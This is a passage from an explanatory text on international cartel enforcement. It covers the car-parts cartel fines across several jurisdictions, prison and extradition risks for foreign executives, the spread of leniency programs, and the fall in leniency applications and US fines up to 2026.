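An investigation could spread from one part to others through a single supplier, as happened with Denso. The FBI searched the company's Michigan office in February 2010. In July 2011 Japan's JFTC raided Denso and six other companies over wipers, radiators, starters and alternators. The others included Mitsubishi Electric, Hitachi, Mitsuba and the radiator maker T.RAD.

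Six months later Denso pleaded guilty in the United States over electronic control units and heater control panels, and promised to cooperate. In November 2012 the JFTC ordered Mitsubishi Electric, Mitsuba, T.RAD and Calsonic Kansei to pay a total of ¥3.4 billion, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *JFTC puts the brakes on car parts cartelists* (2012). Denso had colluded in all four markets but paid nothing. Connor reports that it received immunity in Japan for thermal systems, and it may have been first to report the other parts as well.

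In September 2013, 20 months after Denso had promised to help American prosecutors, Mitsubishi Electric, Hitachi, Mitsuba and T.RAD pleaded guilty in the United States. Their pleas covered starters, alternators, wipers and radiators. DOJ did not say who had supplied the evidence, but Denso could have. Morgan Lewis's list marks a second charge for Hitachi but not for Denso, which would make sense if Denso had American immunity for those parts.

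### Confessing in Tokyo

Japanese suppliers once faced little risk of punishment at home. Michael Smitka, an economist quoted by the European Rubber Journal, said the JFTC had been largely toothless before Japan changed its antitrust law in 2005 and 2009. The JFTC grew from 263 investigators in 2000 to 452 in 2011. Its penalties across all industries rose from $28.7 million in 2001 to $946 million in 2010.

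Japan introduced its own leniency program in 2006. After that, a supplier could no longer assume that files in its Tokyo head office were safe from investigators, because another cartel member could win immunity by reporting the cartel to Japanese officials. Those officials had the power to search the office and worked closely with the Americans and Europeans. Firms seeking immunity also had one more authority to reach before other members did.

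The harness cartels lasted almost four years after the leniency program began, so leniency alone did not end them. Tougher penalties took effect in January 2010, a month before the raids, and may have influenced Furukawa. But the date of its tip is not public, and Furukawa could equally have acted because it heard that Sumitomo was talking to foreign authorities.

The fines on the four harness makers show what the order of confession was worth.

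| Firm | United States ($ million) | Japan ($ million) | EU (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo | not charged by September 2013 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Furukawa | 200 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Yazaki | 470 | 125.8 | 125.3 |
| Fujikura | 20 | 14.4 | not a party |

Immunity from the European Commission spared Sumitomo a fine of €291.6 million, about ten times what it paid in Japan, before allowing for exchange rates. Furukawa was the first to seek leniency in Japan but still owed $200 million in the United States. Although Japan's own authority had become much stronger, a Japanese supplier with large sales abroad gained most by going to foreign authorities first.

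Connor put Japanese fines at $211 million by late 2012, against about $870 million in the United States. In March 2013, the JFTC fined two headlamp makers, Koito and Ichikoh, for rigging bids, according to MLex's *Japan Fair Trade Commission* (2013). The bearings case led to Japan's first criminal antitrust prosecution in four years. NSK's criminal fine was only ¥380 million (about $4 million), according to MarkLines' *NSK fined 380 million yen for price-fixing*. JTEKT had immunity in Japan over bearings but paid $103 million in the United States for bearings and steering.

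Canada also punished suppliers for bids they had rigged in Japan. Yazaki pleaded guilty in Canada in April 2013 and paid a C$30 million fine for rigging bids to supply wire harnesses for Honda and Toyota models built in Canada, according to vLex's *Competition Bureau Imposes Record-Setting Bid-Rigging Fines, But Jurisdictional Questions Remain*. By 2018, thirteen guilty pleas in Canada had led to more than C$86 million in fines.

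### Decisions in Brussels and Beijing

The Commission fined the other four harness makers €141.8 million in July 2013, less than half the fine Sumitomo avoided. Furukawa's fine was small because the Commission estimated its sales by taking its share of supplies for the equivalent car model in Japan and applying that share to what Sumitomo and Yazaki sold in Europe. Furukawa presumably had few comparable European sales of its own, so this method let the Commission fine it for helping others divide the market.

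Leoni applied to the European Commission for leniency on 28 August 2012, 25 days after the Commission had opened formal proceedings, and still received a 20 percent reduction in its fine.

Other firms received immunity over cartels in other parts. Valeo received it for revealing a cartel in vehicle lighting, while two other members paid €26.7 million, according to Evertiq's *Car lighting system producers pay EUR 27M in settlement*. Yet Valeo's Japanese subsidiary had pleaded guilty in the United States in a case about air conditioning systems. The battery maker Clarios received full immunity in a later EU case about starter batteries, PubAffairs Bruxelles reported.

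China's NDRC, which had already punished the LCD panel makers, fined ten Japanese companies 1.24 billion yuan ($201 million) in August 2014. It was the country's largest antitrust penalty up to then, according to Smith's *China hits Japanese auto parts makers with record fine* (2014). Cleary Gottlieb's *China's NDRC Fines Auto Parts and Bearings Companies* reports that the decision covered bearings and 13 parts used in more than 20 car models.

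Sumitomo, which had immunity in Brussels, received the largest Chinese fine, 290.4 million yuan, or about 23 percent of the total. Hitachi and the bearing maker Nachi escaped fines because they had reported their cartels and supplied evidence, according to IndustryWeek's *China Continues Price-Fixing Probe, Fines Japanese Auto Parts Firms $200 Million*. Hitachi had paid $195 million in the United States. JTEKT was fined in China despite its immunity in Japan over bearings.

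According to the NDRC, the parts cartels ended in February 2010, the month of the raids. If Hitachi reported to the NDRC only after pleading guilty in the United States, its confession revealed little that was still secret. But the confession could save Hitachi a fine of 1 to 10 percent of a year's revenue, the range that DW's *China punishes Japanese firms* gives for Chinese antitrust penalties.

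## Prison, extradition and travel risk for executives, 1999 to 2026

In the mid-1990s, before the prison terms in the car parts cases, a foreign manager who had helped run a worldwide cartel could usually settle with American prosecutors by paying a fine and going home. As late as March 1999, no foreign national had served time in the United States for taking part in an international cartel, according to *Charting New Waters in International Cartel Prosecutions* (Hammond, 2006).

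### From fines to prison terms

US prosecutors were in a weak position at first. In 1994 a judge dismissed their industrial diamonds case after they failed to bring foreign defendants and witnesses to court. The Antitrust Division responded by offering foreign executives "no-jail deals", according to *Antitrust Criminal Sanctions* by the defence lawyer Klawiter (2012). Executives who came to the United States, pleaded guilty and helped the investigation paid a fine and avoided prison.

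The deals led to unequal punishments. In the graphite electrodes case, an American chief executive went to prison for 17 months. The foreign chief executive who had run the cartel with him stayed free, and his company paid his fine. In *When Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Applying for Corporate Amnesty*, Hammond (2001) called a $10 million fine on a German company's president the largest antitrust fine on an individual. This was probably the same fine.

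By 1999, firms seeking leniency were supplying much of the evidence that prosecutors had once needed from foreign executives. In May 1999, Kuno Sommer of Roche became the first foreigner to accept a prison term for taking part in an international cartel. For a few more years, the US Antitrust Division offered no-jail deals to foreigners who cooperated early, provided that no equally or less guilty American had accepted or received a prison term. By 2006, it insisted on prison for everyone it prosecuted.

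The table compares foreign defendants with everyone jailed in the Antitrust Division's cases. The figures for foreign defendants come from the Department of Justice's *Average Prison Imposed on Foreign Defendants in International Cartel Cases*, and those for everyone jailed come from Hammond (2008), *Recent Developments, Trends, and Milestones In The Antitrust Division's Criminal Enforcement Program*.

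| Fiscal year | Average term, foreign defendants in international cartels (months) | Average term, all jailed defendants (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3 | 10 |
| 2001 | 3 | 15 |
| 2002 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 2003 | 4.5 | 21 |
| 2004 | 3 | 12 |
| 2005 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 2006 | 6.9 | 9 |
| 2007 | 12 | 31 |

Foreigners served less time partly because prosecutors gave them a discount for surrendering when they could have refused to come to the United States. Foreign executives in the marine hose case of 2007 did not get this discount because they were arrested there. Marine hose carries oil between tankers and storage facilities, and its makers had rigged bids around the world. A cartel member seeking leniency helped the Division film a meeting in Houston, and agents arrested the others in their hotel rooms the next morning. The court took their passports, so they could not go home until they had served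 their sentences or stood trial. Two Frenchmen accepted 14 months each, and three Britons accepted 20, 24 and 30 months. According to Klawiter, foreign executives usually received six to eight months at the time.

Those pleas pushed the average agreed term for foreigners to 20 months in early fiscal year 2008, but the Division put the average at 10 months in fiscal year 2010, according to Mondaq's *Cartel Regulation 2011 Global Overview*. The average for all defendants, domestic and foreign, was about two years between 2009 and 2015, according to Crowell & Moring's *Cartel Enforcement Update* (2019).

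The number of foreigners jailed also grew. Hammond counted 20 who had served time by March 2006 and 31 who had served or were serving sentences by March 2008. By February 2010 there were more than 40. The average was about three a year up to 2006 and at least five a year afterwards.

The possible sentences grew much faster than the actual ones. The 2004 act set a ten-year maximum. The sentencing guidelines had recommended at most 33 months for price-fixing alone, however large the cartel, but from November 2005 they allowed up to nine years for the largest cartels. Few foreigners came close to that, and even the two AU Optronics executives who lost at trial received three years each.

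Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026) reports that prison time in the Division's cases rose by more than 1,200 percent in fiscal year 2025. The rise is so steep mostly because the previous year's figure was low. Even if the 2025 total had equalled the 31,391 days imposed in 2007, the previous year's total would have been only about 2,400 days, less than the yearly average in the 1990s. The increase also covers domestic crimes, so it is a poor measure of the risk to executives based abroad.

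### Carve-outs

Executives carved out of their firm's plea agreement lose its protection and must negotiate with prosecutors for themselves. In the mid-1990s the Division normally carved out one person per company. In 1999 it carved out four each from Roche and BASF, and six of those eight later went to prison. Rhône-Poulenc's immunity protected all its cooperating staff.

A carve-out could hurt an executive even if no charges followed. Klawiter found that prosecutors charged only a limited share of the people they carved out. But the lists were public, so employers, customers and creditors could see them. Some executives spent years not knowing whether they could safely travel. The lists could also include people who had only refused to cooperate. In April 2013 the Division limited carve-outs to potential targets it had reason to believe were involved in crimes, and began filing the names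 of uncharged people under seal.

Carve-outs could also damage the company, because managers who stayed abroad as fugitives could no longer safely visit American customers or the company's American offices. Seven senior managers of the Japanese firms Daicel and Ueno were in this position after prosecutors charged them in a food preservatives case.

### Watch lists, Red Notices and visas

The Division uses border watches to learn when a foreign suspect or witness enters the United States. Agents can question him, and he commits a further crime if he lies. They can also serve him with a subpoena, and prosecutors can charge him with contempt if he then leaves without testifying. If he is already under indictment, prosecutors will probably ask a court to hold him until his trial is over.

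An executive can avoid a border watch by staying out of the United States. But since 2001 the Division has also sought Red Notices, which are Interpol requests to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. Many countries treat a Red Notice as grounds for arrest while the United States seeks extradition. Indian police arrested a Japanese antitrust fugitive in Delhi in December 2002. Grand juries can also bring charges under seal, so an executive may travel without knowing he has been charged.

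Prosecutors also encourage foreign executives to surrender by settling in advance whether they can still travel to the United States. A conviction can normally keep a foreigner out of the country, but a 1996 agreement with the immigration authorities allows plea agreements to include protection from this. The government promises not to remove the executive because of the conviction and waives the bar on visas for temporary visits, provided he keeps cooperating.

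### Surrender or stay at home

According to Klawiter, foreign executives surrender because they want to travel again, don't want to spend years fearing arrest, and expect their employer to reward them for helping it settle. European and Asian firms often kept convicted managers, while American firms usually dismissed them. Most of those who surrendered served their time in minimum-security camps.

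An executive's choice can be put in the same terms as a firm's. Let S be the prison term on offer, T the burden of giving up travel, q the chance that police arrest him abroad anyway, and L the time he would then spend in custody. If he measures T in months of prison he would accept to avoid that burden, he should surrender if

S < T + qL.

If T is 6 months, q is 10 percent and L is 24 months, the right side is 8.4 months, so he should accept an offer of six months but refuse one of twelve. A manager near retirement might put T at only one month. His limit would then be 3.4 months, so he would refuse both offers.

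Prosecutors who demand longer terms therefore risk fewer surrenders. Klawiter warned of this, and it may help explain why foreigners' terms stayed well below the legal maximum. Red Notices help prosecutors by raising both q and T. With the first executive's figures, a 12-month offer becomes acceptable once q, the chance of arrest, passes 25 percent. But q stays close to zero for an executive who never leaves home and whose country won't extradite him.

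### Ian Norris and the need for a crime in both countries

Extradition treaties usually require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. A state that punishes price-fixing only with company fines can therefore refuse to hand over someone accused of it. The two offences need not have the same name, because courts look at what the accused did.

The case of Ian Norris, a British executive, tested the limits of that principle. American prosecutors accused him of fixing the prices of carbon products between 1989 and 2000 and of obstructing their investigation. Britain did not make price-fixing by individuals a specific crime until 2003. In 2005 a London magistrates' court nevertheless approved his extradition on the price-fixing charge, reasoning that a dishonest cartel would already have been a criminal conspiracy to defraud. Hammond cited the ruling in 2006 as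 evidence that extradition had become a real threat.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to extradite Norris for price-fixing but allowed it for obstruction, according to McDermott's *First Successful Extradition of Foreign National for Price-Fixing Violation*. Britain sent him to the United States in March 2010, after seven years of litigation, and a court there convicted him and sent him to prison. He could probably have avoided extradition if he had not attempted a cover-up. The ruling offers less protection to British executives who fixed prices after the 2003 law took effect, since their conduct could be a crime in both countries.

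### Romano Pisciotti's stopover in Frankfurt

Romano Pisciotti, an Italian former executive of the marine hose maker Parker ITR, chose not to go to the United States to settle his case, and a grand jury charged him under seal in August 2010. On 17 June 2013, German police arrested him at Frankfurt airport, where he was changing planes on his way from Nigeria to Italy. According to Hogan Lovells, he had not known about the Interpol Red Notice for his arrest.

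German criminal law specifically covers bid-rigging. The Frankfurt court noted that oil companies had invited tenders and that the hose makers had allegedly decided beforehand who would win, as Mondaq explains. It therefore found dual criminality. The same reasoning could apply to many of the car parts cartels, but it applies less easily to airlines agreeing on a surcharge.

Germany extradited Pisciotti in April 2014. The Department of Justice's *First Ever Extradition on Antitrust Charge* describes this as the first extradition on an antitrust charge that the department had won in litigation. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison, with credit for more than nine months in German custody, and a $50,000 fine. Connolly's *DOJ Fugitive Page (And the Fugitive Disentitlement Doctrine)* (2025) puts his total time in custody at 669 days.

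His sentence was no longer than those of two of the three Britons who had pleaded guilty in 2007. Holding out gained him several years of freedom, but he lost control over when and where he would be arrested. In 2016, Hogan Lovells found that he was unemployed because employers could find his case online.

Pisciotti argued that Germany had discriminated against him because it would not have extradited a German citizen to the United States. He sued Germany for damages, and the Berlin court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could treat him differently from its own citizens if it had first given Italy the chance to claim him for prosecution there. Italy had not claimed him. The ruling gives an EU citizen arrested while travelling some protection, but only if his home country wants to prosecute him, and a government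 that sees company fines as the proper penalty for price-fixing has little reason to do so.

### Maria Ullings and the fugitives since 2020

Maria Ullings, a former cargo executive at the Dutch airline Martinair, had been a fugitive for nearly ten years when Italian authorities arrested her. Italy extradited her in January 2020 (Morrison Foerster, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*, 2025). Her case went further than Pisciotti's because it concerned price-fixing on air freight rather than bid rigging. In March 2020 the Division also secured the extradition of Eun Soo Kim, a former account manager in the car parts industry.

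Norris fought extradition from his own country, while Pisciotti and Ullings were arrested abroad. Many governments refuse to extradite their own citizens, so a fugitive can face a greater risk of extradition when he travels than when he stays home.

The policy of insisting on prison later became less absolute, and some cases ended in negotiation. In 2024 Jim Chu, who had fixed the prices of foam sleeves for drinks cans, agreed to a $300,000 fine about five years after his indictment, and prosecutors recommended no prison. His cartel had affected only about $2.7 million of sales, and no other defendant had gone to prison. In March 2025 a fugitive in a case about fuel for American forces in South Korea agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour instead of the original felonies. Morrison Foerster suggests that prosecutors may have wanted to avoid a long extradition fight, or that their evidence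 may have weakened with age.

In February 2025, the Division and the FBI launched a public list of people who had been charged with antitrust and related crimes but had not appeared in court. Connolly, a former Division prosecutor, counted 77 names. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), they came from the car parts, air cargo and military fuel cases, among others.

Klawiter counted more than 45 foreign executives who had accepted American prison terms by early 2012. Adding the 30 jailed over car parts gives roughly 75, so staying away seems to have been about as common as serving time. The comparison is rough because the two prison counts may overlap, and the FBI's list covers crimes other than cartels and omits people charged under seal.

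American courts may refuse to hear a fugitive defendant who won't appear in person, even one who has never been to the United States. Connolly argues that such defendants should at least be able to challenge from abroad an indictment that is invalid on its face, for example because prosecutors brought it too late. At present they would have to come to the United States, where they would face arrest and probably lose their passports until trial.

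### Does fear of prison make firms confess?

Hammond told lawyers in 2001 that a firm's executives had the most at stake in its decision to seek leniency. In 2006 he reported that some cartels had fixed prices in other countries but not in the United States, because their members feared prison there. He did not name these cartels, and his examples concern whether executives collude rather than whether a firm later confesses.

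The timing of the early confessions suggests that fear of prison was not their main cause. Rhône-Poulenc approached the Division around February 1999, before any foreigner had gone to an American prison for an international cartel. By 2001 foreign firms were seeking leniency almost as often as American ones, although courts had sentenced only six foreigners to prison for antitrust offences in the previous two fiscal years. Foreign managers could still have feared being the first to go to prison, but large fines were the more established threat.

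Klawiter's account also suggests that leniency helped make it possible to imprison foreign executives. Once firms were bringing in evidence, the Division could risk losing a foreign witness by demanding that he serve time. Longer sentences may then have encouraged more firms to confess, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Firms confess to the European Commission even though it cannot jail anyone, which shows that fines can be enough to make leniency attractive. But many of these firms, including Micron and Lufthansa, were also confessing to American prosecutors, so going to Brussels as well added little burden. Cartels confined to Europe would be a cleaner test, though some member states can imprison executives.

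How much prison matters in a firm's decision to confess depends on who makes that decision. In the first worked example, the threshold for confessing is 31 percent if the firm ignores prison, but 16 percent if guilty executives control the decision and fear prison as much as the fine and damages combined. Some firms seem to have given their executives' freedom little weight. Lawyers for foreign executives told the Division that companies had brought them in too late to save their clients, and that company lawyers had never properly explained the personal risk.

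The threat of prison has not been enough to keep firms applying for leniency. Mondaq reports that the Antitrust Division was struggling to persuade firms to come forward when its cartel penalties had fallen to a record low of $2 million in a year. The maximum prison sentence was still ten years, but a firm that saw few prosecutions had less reason to think anyone would go to prison.

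## The spread of leniency programs, 1996 to 2026

While American prosecutors increased the personal risk for executives, other governments copied the American leniency program. By Hammond's count, one jurisdiction had a program in 1990 and more than 50 did by 2010. The OECD found programs in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its latest survey. Ten had introduced theirs in the previous decade, most recently Ireland in 2023.

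Canada had some form of leniency from 1991, the EU from 1996, South Korea from 1997, Brazil from 2000 and Japan from 2006. China's antimonopoly law, in force since 2008, also lets officials spare a firm that reports a cartel.

Many of these programs receive few applications. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta 2023), a background note for the OECD, reports that six OECD jurisdictions each received more than 100 applications between 2015 and 2021, while four received none. In Latin America and the Caribbean, only three of 13 jurisdictions with a program received at least one application every year. The 20 busiest programs were 14 to 17 years old on average, and the least active about six. Firms seem to need time to learn whether an authority keeps its promises and can catch them without help.

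### How the EU rules changed in 2002

Under the EU's 1996 rules, the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation could count on a fine reduction of at least 75 percent, but the Commission decided whether to cancel the rest. The firm might wait years to learn the result, as Rhône-Poulenc did.

In the earlier Commission-only example, a firm that counted on only the 75 percent reduction would expect to pay $50 million of a $200 million fine. Its threshold for confessing would be 64 percent, compared with 44 percent if immunity were certain.

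Under its 2002 rules, the Commission offered full immunity to the first firm whose evidence let officials carry out an inspection or prove the infringement. It now confirmed the immunity in writing early in the case, as it did for Micron, on condition that the firm kept cooperating. It also dropped the ban on immunity for cartel leaders, which had excluded Roche.

Hammond argued that the EU's 1996 rules were too unpredictable to persuade many firms to report themselves. He added that, after Canada reformed its program in 2000 and the EU did so in 2002, the American, Canadian and EU programs were similar enough for firms to apply to all three at once. But European fines were also rising. Before 1990, the largest total fine in a cartel case was 60 million ecus, spread over 23 petrochemical producers. From 2006, the Commission imposed more than €1 billion in fines a year. The effect of clearer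 rules is therefore hard to separate from that of larger fines, as with the American reform of 1993.

### How authorities work together

A firm that confesses in both Washington and Brussels does not automatically allow the two authorities to compare what it told them. A 2014 OECD recommendation on international cooperation excludes special national rules on leniency material from its provisions on exchanging information, so authorities usually ask the applicant for a waiver. A full waiver lets them discuss the applicant's evidence with each other, while a limited one may cover only procedure, such as the date of a raid.

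The timing of raids matters because a raid in one country warns cartel members in others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* says that its Antitrust Division talks with foreign authorities about the timing of searches, investigative strategy and how to calculate fines. The Division has antitrust cooperation agreements with 15 jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and China.

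Prosecutors can also seek evidence held abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to take steps such as searching an office or questioning a witness. This can avoid some blocking laws, such as France's, which exempts requests made under treaties.

Authorities also try to keep confessions away from customers who are suing. American courts can order a company to hand over documents, so a written confession to the European Commission could end up with claimants seeking triple damages. The Commission therefore lets firms confess orally. Officials record and transcribe the statement at their own offices, and the firm keeps no copy. Since 2019 firms have also been able to submit statements through a secure online system.

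An oral statement protects the confession but not existing emails and meeting notes. It also does little for a firm with American immunity that wants its damages reduced, because that firm must tell claimants the facts anyway. The protection matters more to a firm that has immunity in the European Union but not in the United States.

Immunity from one authority does not bind the others, so cooperation among authorities makes confession riskier for a firm that applies in only one place. A firm with immunity may also still be prosecuted for other offences. Immunity spared the Swiss bank UBS a €2.5 billion EU fine for its part in a cartel in yen interest rates. According to Lapenta, American prosecutors still pursued it for wire fraud, and it paid fines to American and British financial regulators.

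A firm in a worldwide cartel may need to be the first to apply for leniency with many authorities. If it had a 95 percent chance of being first at each of ten authorities, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 60 percent chance of being first at all ten. The real chance is probably higher, because a firm that is ahead of its partners in one place will often be ahead elsewhere. A 2022 OECD proposal would let a firm file a marker with one body, which would notify every affected authority and hold the firm's place with all of them. Patent law already has a similar system.

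### Regional bodies

The European Commission is the most successful regional body to offer leniency. Lapenta cites a review of its cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations began with an immunity applicant. In Spain, 36 of the 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications.

The EU has also partly solved the problem of multiple applications. A firm that applies to the Commission can send short summary applications to national authorities. If the Commission drops the case, a national authority must let the firm complete its application. The authority must treat the completed application as filed on the date of the summary, so the firm keeps its place in the queue, provided the summary covered the same products, countries and period.

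Without such coordination, confessing to one authority can expose a firm to another. Lapenta gives the example of the Andean Community, which consists of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Its secretariat fined members of a cartel using information from a leniency application in Ecuador, which the Ecuadorian authority had passed on. Because the confession was made to a national authority, the case is little evidence of whether firms would confess directly to the regional body.

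COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, also has its own competition commission. It is unconfirmed whether any firm has sought leniency there.

### Profit margins and mergers after leniency laws

Because countries adopted leniency programs in different years, researchers can compare firms in a country that has just adopted one with firms elsewhere at the same time. This helps separate the program's effect from events such as a worldwide recession, which should affect both groups. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019) made this comparison for laws passed between 1990 and 2012 in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*.

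They looked at gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making a product. If a chemical costs $9 a kilo to make, a cartel price of $12 gives a margin of 25 percent, while a competitive price of $10 gives 10 percent. Margins fell among firms affected by the new laws, which suggests that some had been colluding and could no longer keep prices up. An earlier version of the study, *Busted! Now What?* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2014), also found that authorities convicted more cartels after the laws passed.

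But firms also responded to leniency programs by merging. Two producers that can no longer secretly agree on a price can legally set one after they merge. Žaldokas reports in *How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?* that these mergers lowered customer firms' share prices, which suggests that investors expected those customers to pay more. He concludes that leniency works best alongside strict merger control.

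Other explanations remain possible even though countries adopted leniency at different times. A government that adopts leniency may also raise fines or strengthen its competition authority at about the same time, so the estimated effect of leniency could include the effect of the whole reform. Margins can also fall for reasons unrelated to cartels. The increase in mergers makes the result more convincing, since firms that had never colluded would have had little reason to respond to a leniency law by buying their competitors.

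Firms can also soften competition by buying a small stake in a competitor. Suppose a price cut would earn a firm $10 million and cost its rival $9 million. If the firm owns 20 percent of the rival, it bears $1.8 million of that loss, which makes the price cut less attractive. *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions* (Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2022) examines such purchases in 63 countries. It finds that purchases of stakes in domestic competitors rose sharply and immediately after a country adopted a leniency law, but only where the program was considered effective. Purchases of stakes in firms that were not competitors did not increase, so a general rise in share-buying cannot explain the result.

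Cross-border purchases did not increase either. This may mean national leniency laws disturbed domestic cartels more than international ones, though buying a stake in a foreign competitor may be harder.

In *The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement*, Marx and Zhou (2018) followed cartel members that the European Commission had caught over 28 years. Former cartel partners merged much faster after their cartel ended, and EU leniency appeared to speed this up. But the mergers were concentrated in a few industries and usually involved only a minority of a cartel's members.

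### Cartel discoveries in the United States

A 2009 study by the economist Nathan Miller tested the American program using 20 years of prosecutions. Lapenta reports that cartel discoveries rose immediately after the program changed, then quickly fell back to their earlier level. The increase remained after Miller controlled for the business cycle, the Antitrust Division's budget and the size of fines. He took the later fall as a sign that leniency had deterred firms from forming cartels.

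It is hard to tell from the number of cartels found each year whether leniency has raised the detection rate. Suppose a country has 100 secret cartels, ten new ones form each year, and the authorities find 10 percent annually. They find ten a year, and the total stays at 100. If leniency doubles the detection rate to 20 percent, they find 20 in the first year. The number of cartels then shrinks until there are only 50, and the authorities again find ten a year.

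In this example, leniency halves how long each cartel lasts and how many exist at any one time, but firms start new ones as often as before. A return to the old rate of discovery therefore doesn't show that fewer firms are starting cartels. A fall below that rate would be better evidence. Researchers also see only discovered cartels, which may differ from the rest.

In *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program*, Harrington and Chang (2015) built a model in which leniency can increase the number of cartels under plausible conditions. Leniency cases take up staff who would otherwise look for cartels, so a cartel whose members trust one another is less likely to be caught. If penalties are low, the extra cartels can outnumber those exposed by confessions. This result is theoretical, but it gives authorities a reason to keep searching even when many firms confess.

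### Why applications fell after 2015

Between 2015 and 2021, leniency applications fell by 58 percent in OECD countries and by 65 percent across 51 jurisdictions worldwide, according to Lapenta. These counts include applications for reduced fines as well as for immunity. The table uses newer OECD figures, which exclude the United States. Its last column is calculated from the yearly changes.

| Year | Change from previous year | Level (2015 = 100) |
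|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The pandemic explains part of the drop in leniency applications. Authorities carried out 64 percent fewer raids in 2020, so firms had less reason to fear discovery. But applications had already fallen by about a third before the pandemic.

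Many lawyers blame damages claims for the fall in leniency applications. A 2014 EU directive made it easier for customers to sue, which raised the damages a firm pays after confessing. Immunity recipients are also easy targets for these claims. They seldom appeal (Lufthansa was an exception), so the decisions against them become final before those against their partners. In an experiment described by Lapenta, volunteers played a pricing game in which they could collude and then confess. They confessed less often when customers could claim damages, though the difference was not statistically significant. The directive cannot be the whole explanation, since applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages had not recently changed.

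Overreliance on leniency is another possible cause. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Commission opened only six cartel investigations between 2020 and 2024. A cartel member that sees few investigations may conclude that it has little to fear unless a partner confesses. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm can stay silent until it sees a 16 percent chance that its partner will confess. That threshold rises to 24 percent if the authorities' chance of finding the cartel unaided falls from 15 to 5 percent.

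Settlements may also encourage firms to delay seeking leniency, since a firm that expects a discount for settling can first see whether the authority finds a strong case against it. A review of Ecuador's competition policy found that such deals had undermined the country's leniency program.

The effect of criminal penalties is less clear. After Australia introduced prison for cartel offences in 2009, it received fewer leniency applications over the next four years. Executives who fear prison may work harder to stop their partners from confessing. In the United States, by contrast, applications rose sharply as prosecutors grew tougher, but the 1993 reform had also promised protection to cooperating staff.

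Leniency applications are also expensive to prepare. In a survey conducted in 2019 and 2020, 17 percent of practitioners and 13 percent of regulators named this burden as the main reason for the decline.

A more hopeful explanation is that firms are forming fewer cartels. Lapenta doubts this, because studies of the EU and the United States suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected has been high and fairly stable for decades. He concludes that no single cause accounts for the fall.

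The counts may also exaggerate the decline in firms' willingness to confess, because one international cartel can produce applications in many countries. The car parts investigation alone led to 164 markers in Canada by 2011. If fewer cases of that size were open after 2015, the totals would fall sharply even if firms were almost as willing to confess as before. This is a guess, since the published totals do not show how many applications concern the same cartel.

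### The recovery and its limits

Authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). Linklaters linked the recovery to reforms meant to make leniency more attractive. The clearer guidance that the Commission published in 2022 may have helped, but India, the United States, Canada and Australia have made their changes only since February 2024, after the 2023 peak. Applications fell by 20 percent in 2024.

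Raids may have contributed to the growth in leniency applications. They more than doubled in 2021 after collapsing in 2020, and applications grew fastest in 2022 and 2023. Firms may have needed time to notice the greater risk and investigate their own conduct, but a few years of data are not enough to establish this.

The evidence for 2025 is mixed. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* (2026) counts 26 decided cases involving immunity or leniency, up from 21 in 2024. Many of the applications in those cases must be several years old. The Commission's director for cartels called the number of new applications "healthy", and Canada and Singapore reported increases. The reward for confessing to the Commission can still be very large. Clarios, which had immunity in the EU starter battery case, avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion.

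In October 2025 Britain increased the advantage of confessing before an investigation begins. Now only the first firm to file a marker before an investigation is certain of immunity from fines and prosecution, and of protection against director bans and bans on bidding for public contracts.

### The fall in American fines

The United States, meanwhile, has almost stopped fining international cartels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Total Criminal Fines & Penalties* (2025) puts criminal antitrust fines at $3.6 billion in fiscal year 2015, $529 million in 2020 and $2 million in 2022. They rose to $267 million in 2023, then fell to $10.6 million in 2024.

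Buckland, Fresquez and colleagues' *2026 Global Cartel Forecast* (2026) reports American cartel fines of only $6 million for 2025. The true figure may be lower. The Justice Department's budget request gives just over $6 million for the fiscal year, but that total includes restitution to victims. A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) puts fines for the calendar year at $1.6 million.

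The two law firms also disagree about the rest of the world. Buckland and colleagues say that global cartel fines kept falling in 2025, while A&O Shearman reports an increase from about $600 million to $3.3 billion. A&O Shearman's figures look more reliable because the firm breaks them down by authority. They include $971 million in fines from the European Commission and a record Italian fine of $1.1 billion on seven oil companies. A few large decisions account for most of the increase, so it may not last.

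American prosecutors remain active despite low fines. The U.S. Department of Justice reported about 180 open criminal antitrust investigations in February 2026, and the number of prison sentences rose from five in fiscal year 2024 to 13 in 2025. But the cases have changed. Nearly half of the open investigations come from a task force on public contracts, according to Sidley. Recent convictions involved asphalt in Michigan, roofing in Florida and firefighting services in Idaho.

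Buckland and colleagues attribute the change partly to the Trump administration's "America First" agenda, which shifted attention to domestic cases. They also point to the departure of more than 4,000 people from the Justice Department as a whole in 2025. Steptoe's *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations* notes that Abigail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, left in February 2026, reportedly after tensions with the White House.

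The Division says it used to rely mainly on leniency applicants for its larger international investigations. It now puts more effort into finding cartels itself, with secret recordings, wiretaps and rewards for whistleblowers. If this works, it should raise p and bring in more applicants. The published results so far are mostly domestic, so foreign executives have little new reason to worry.

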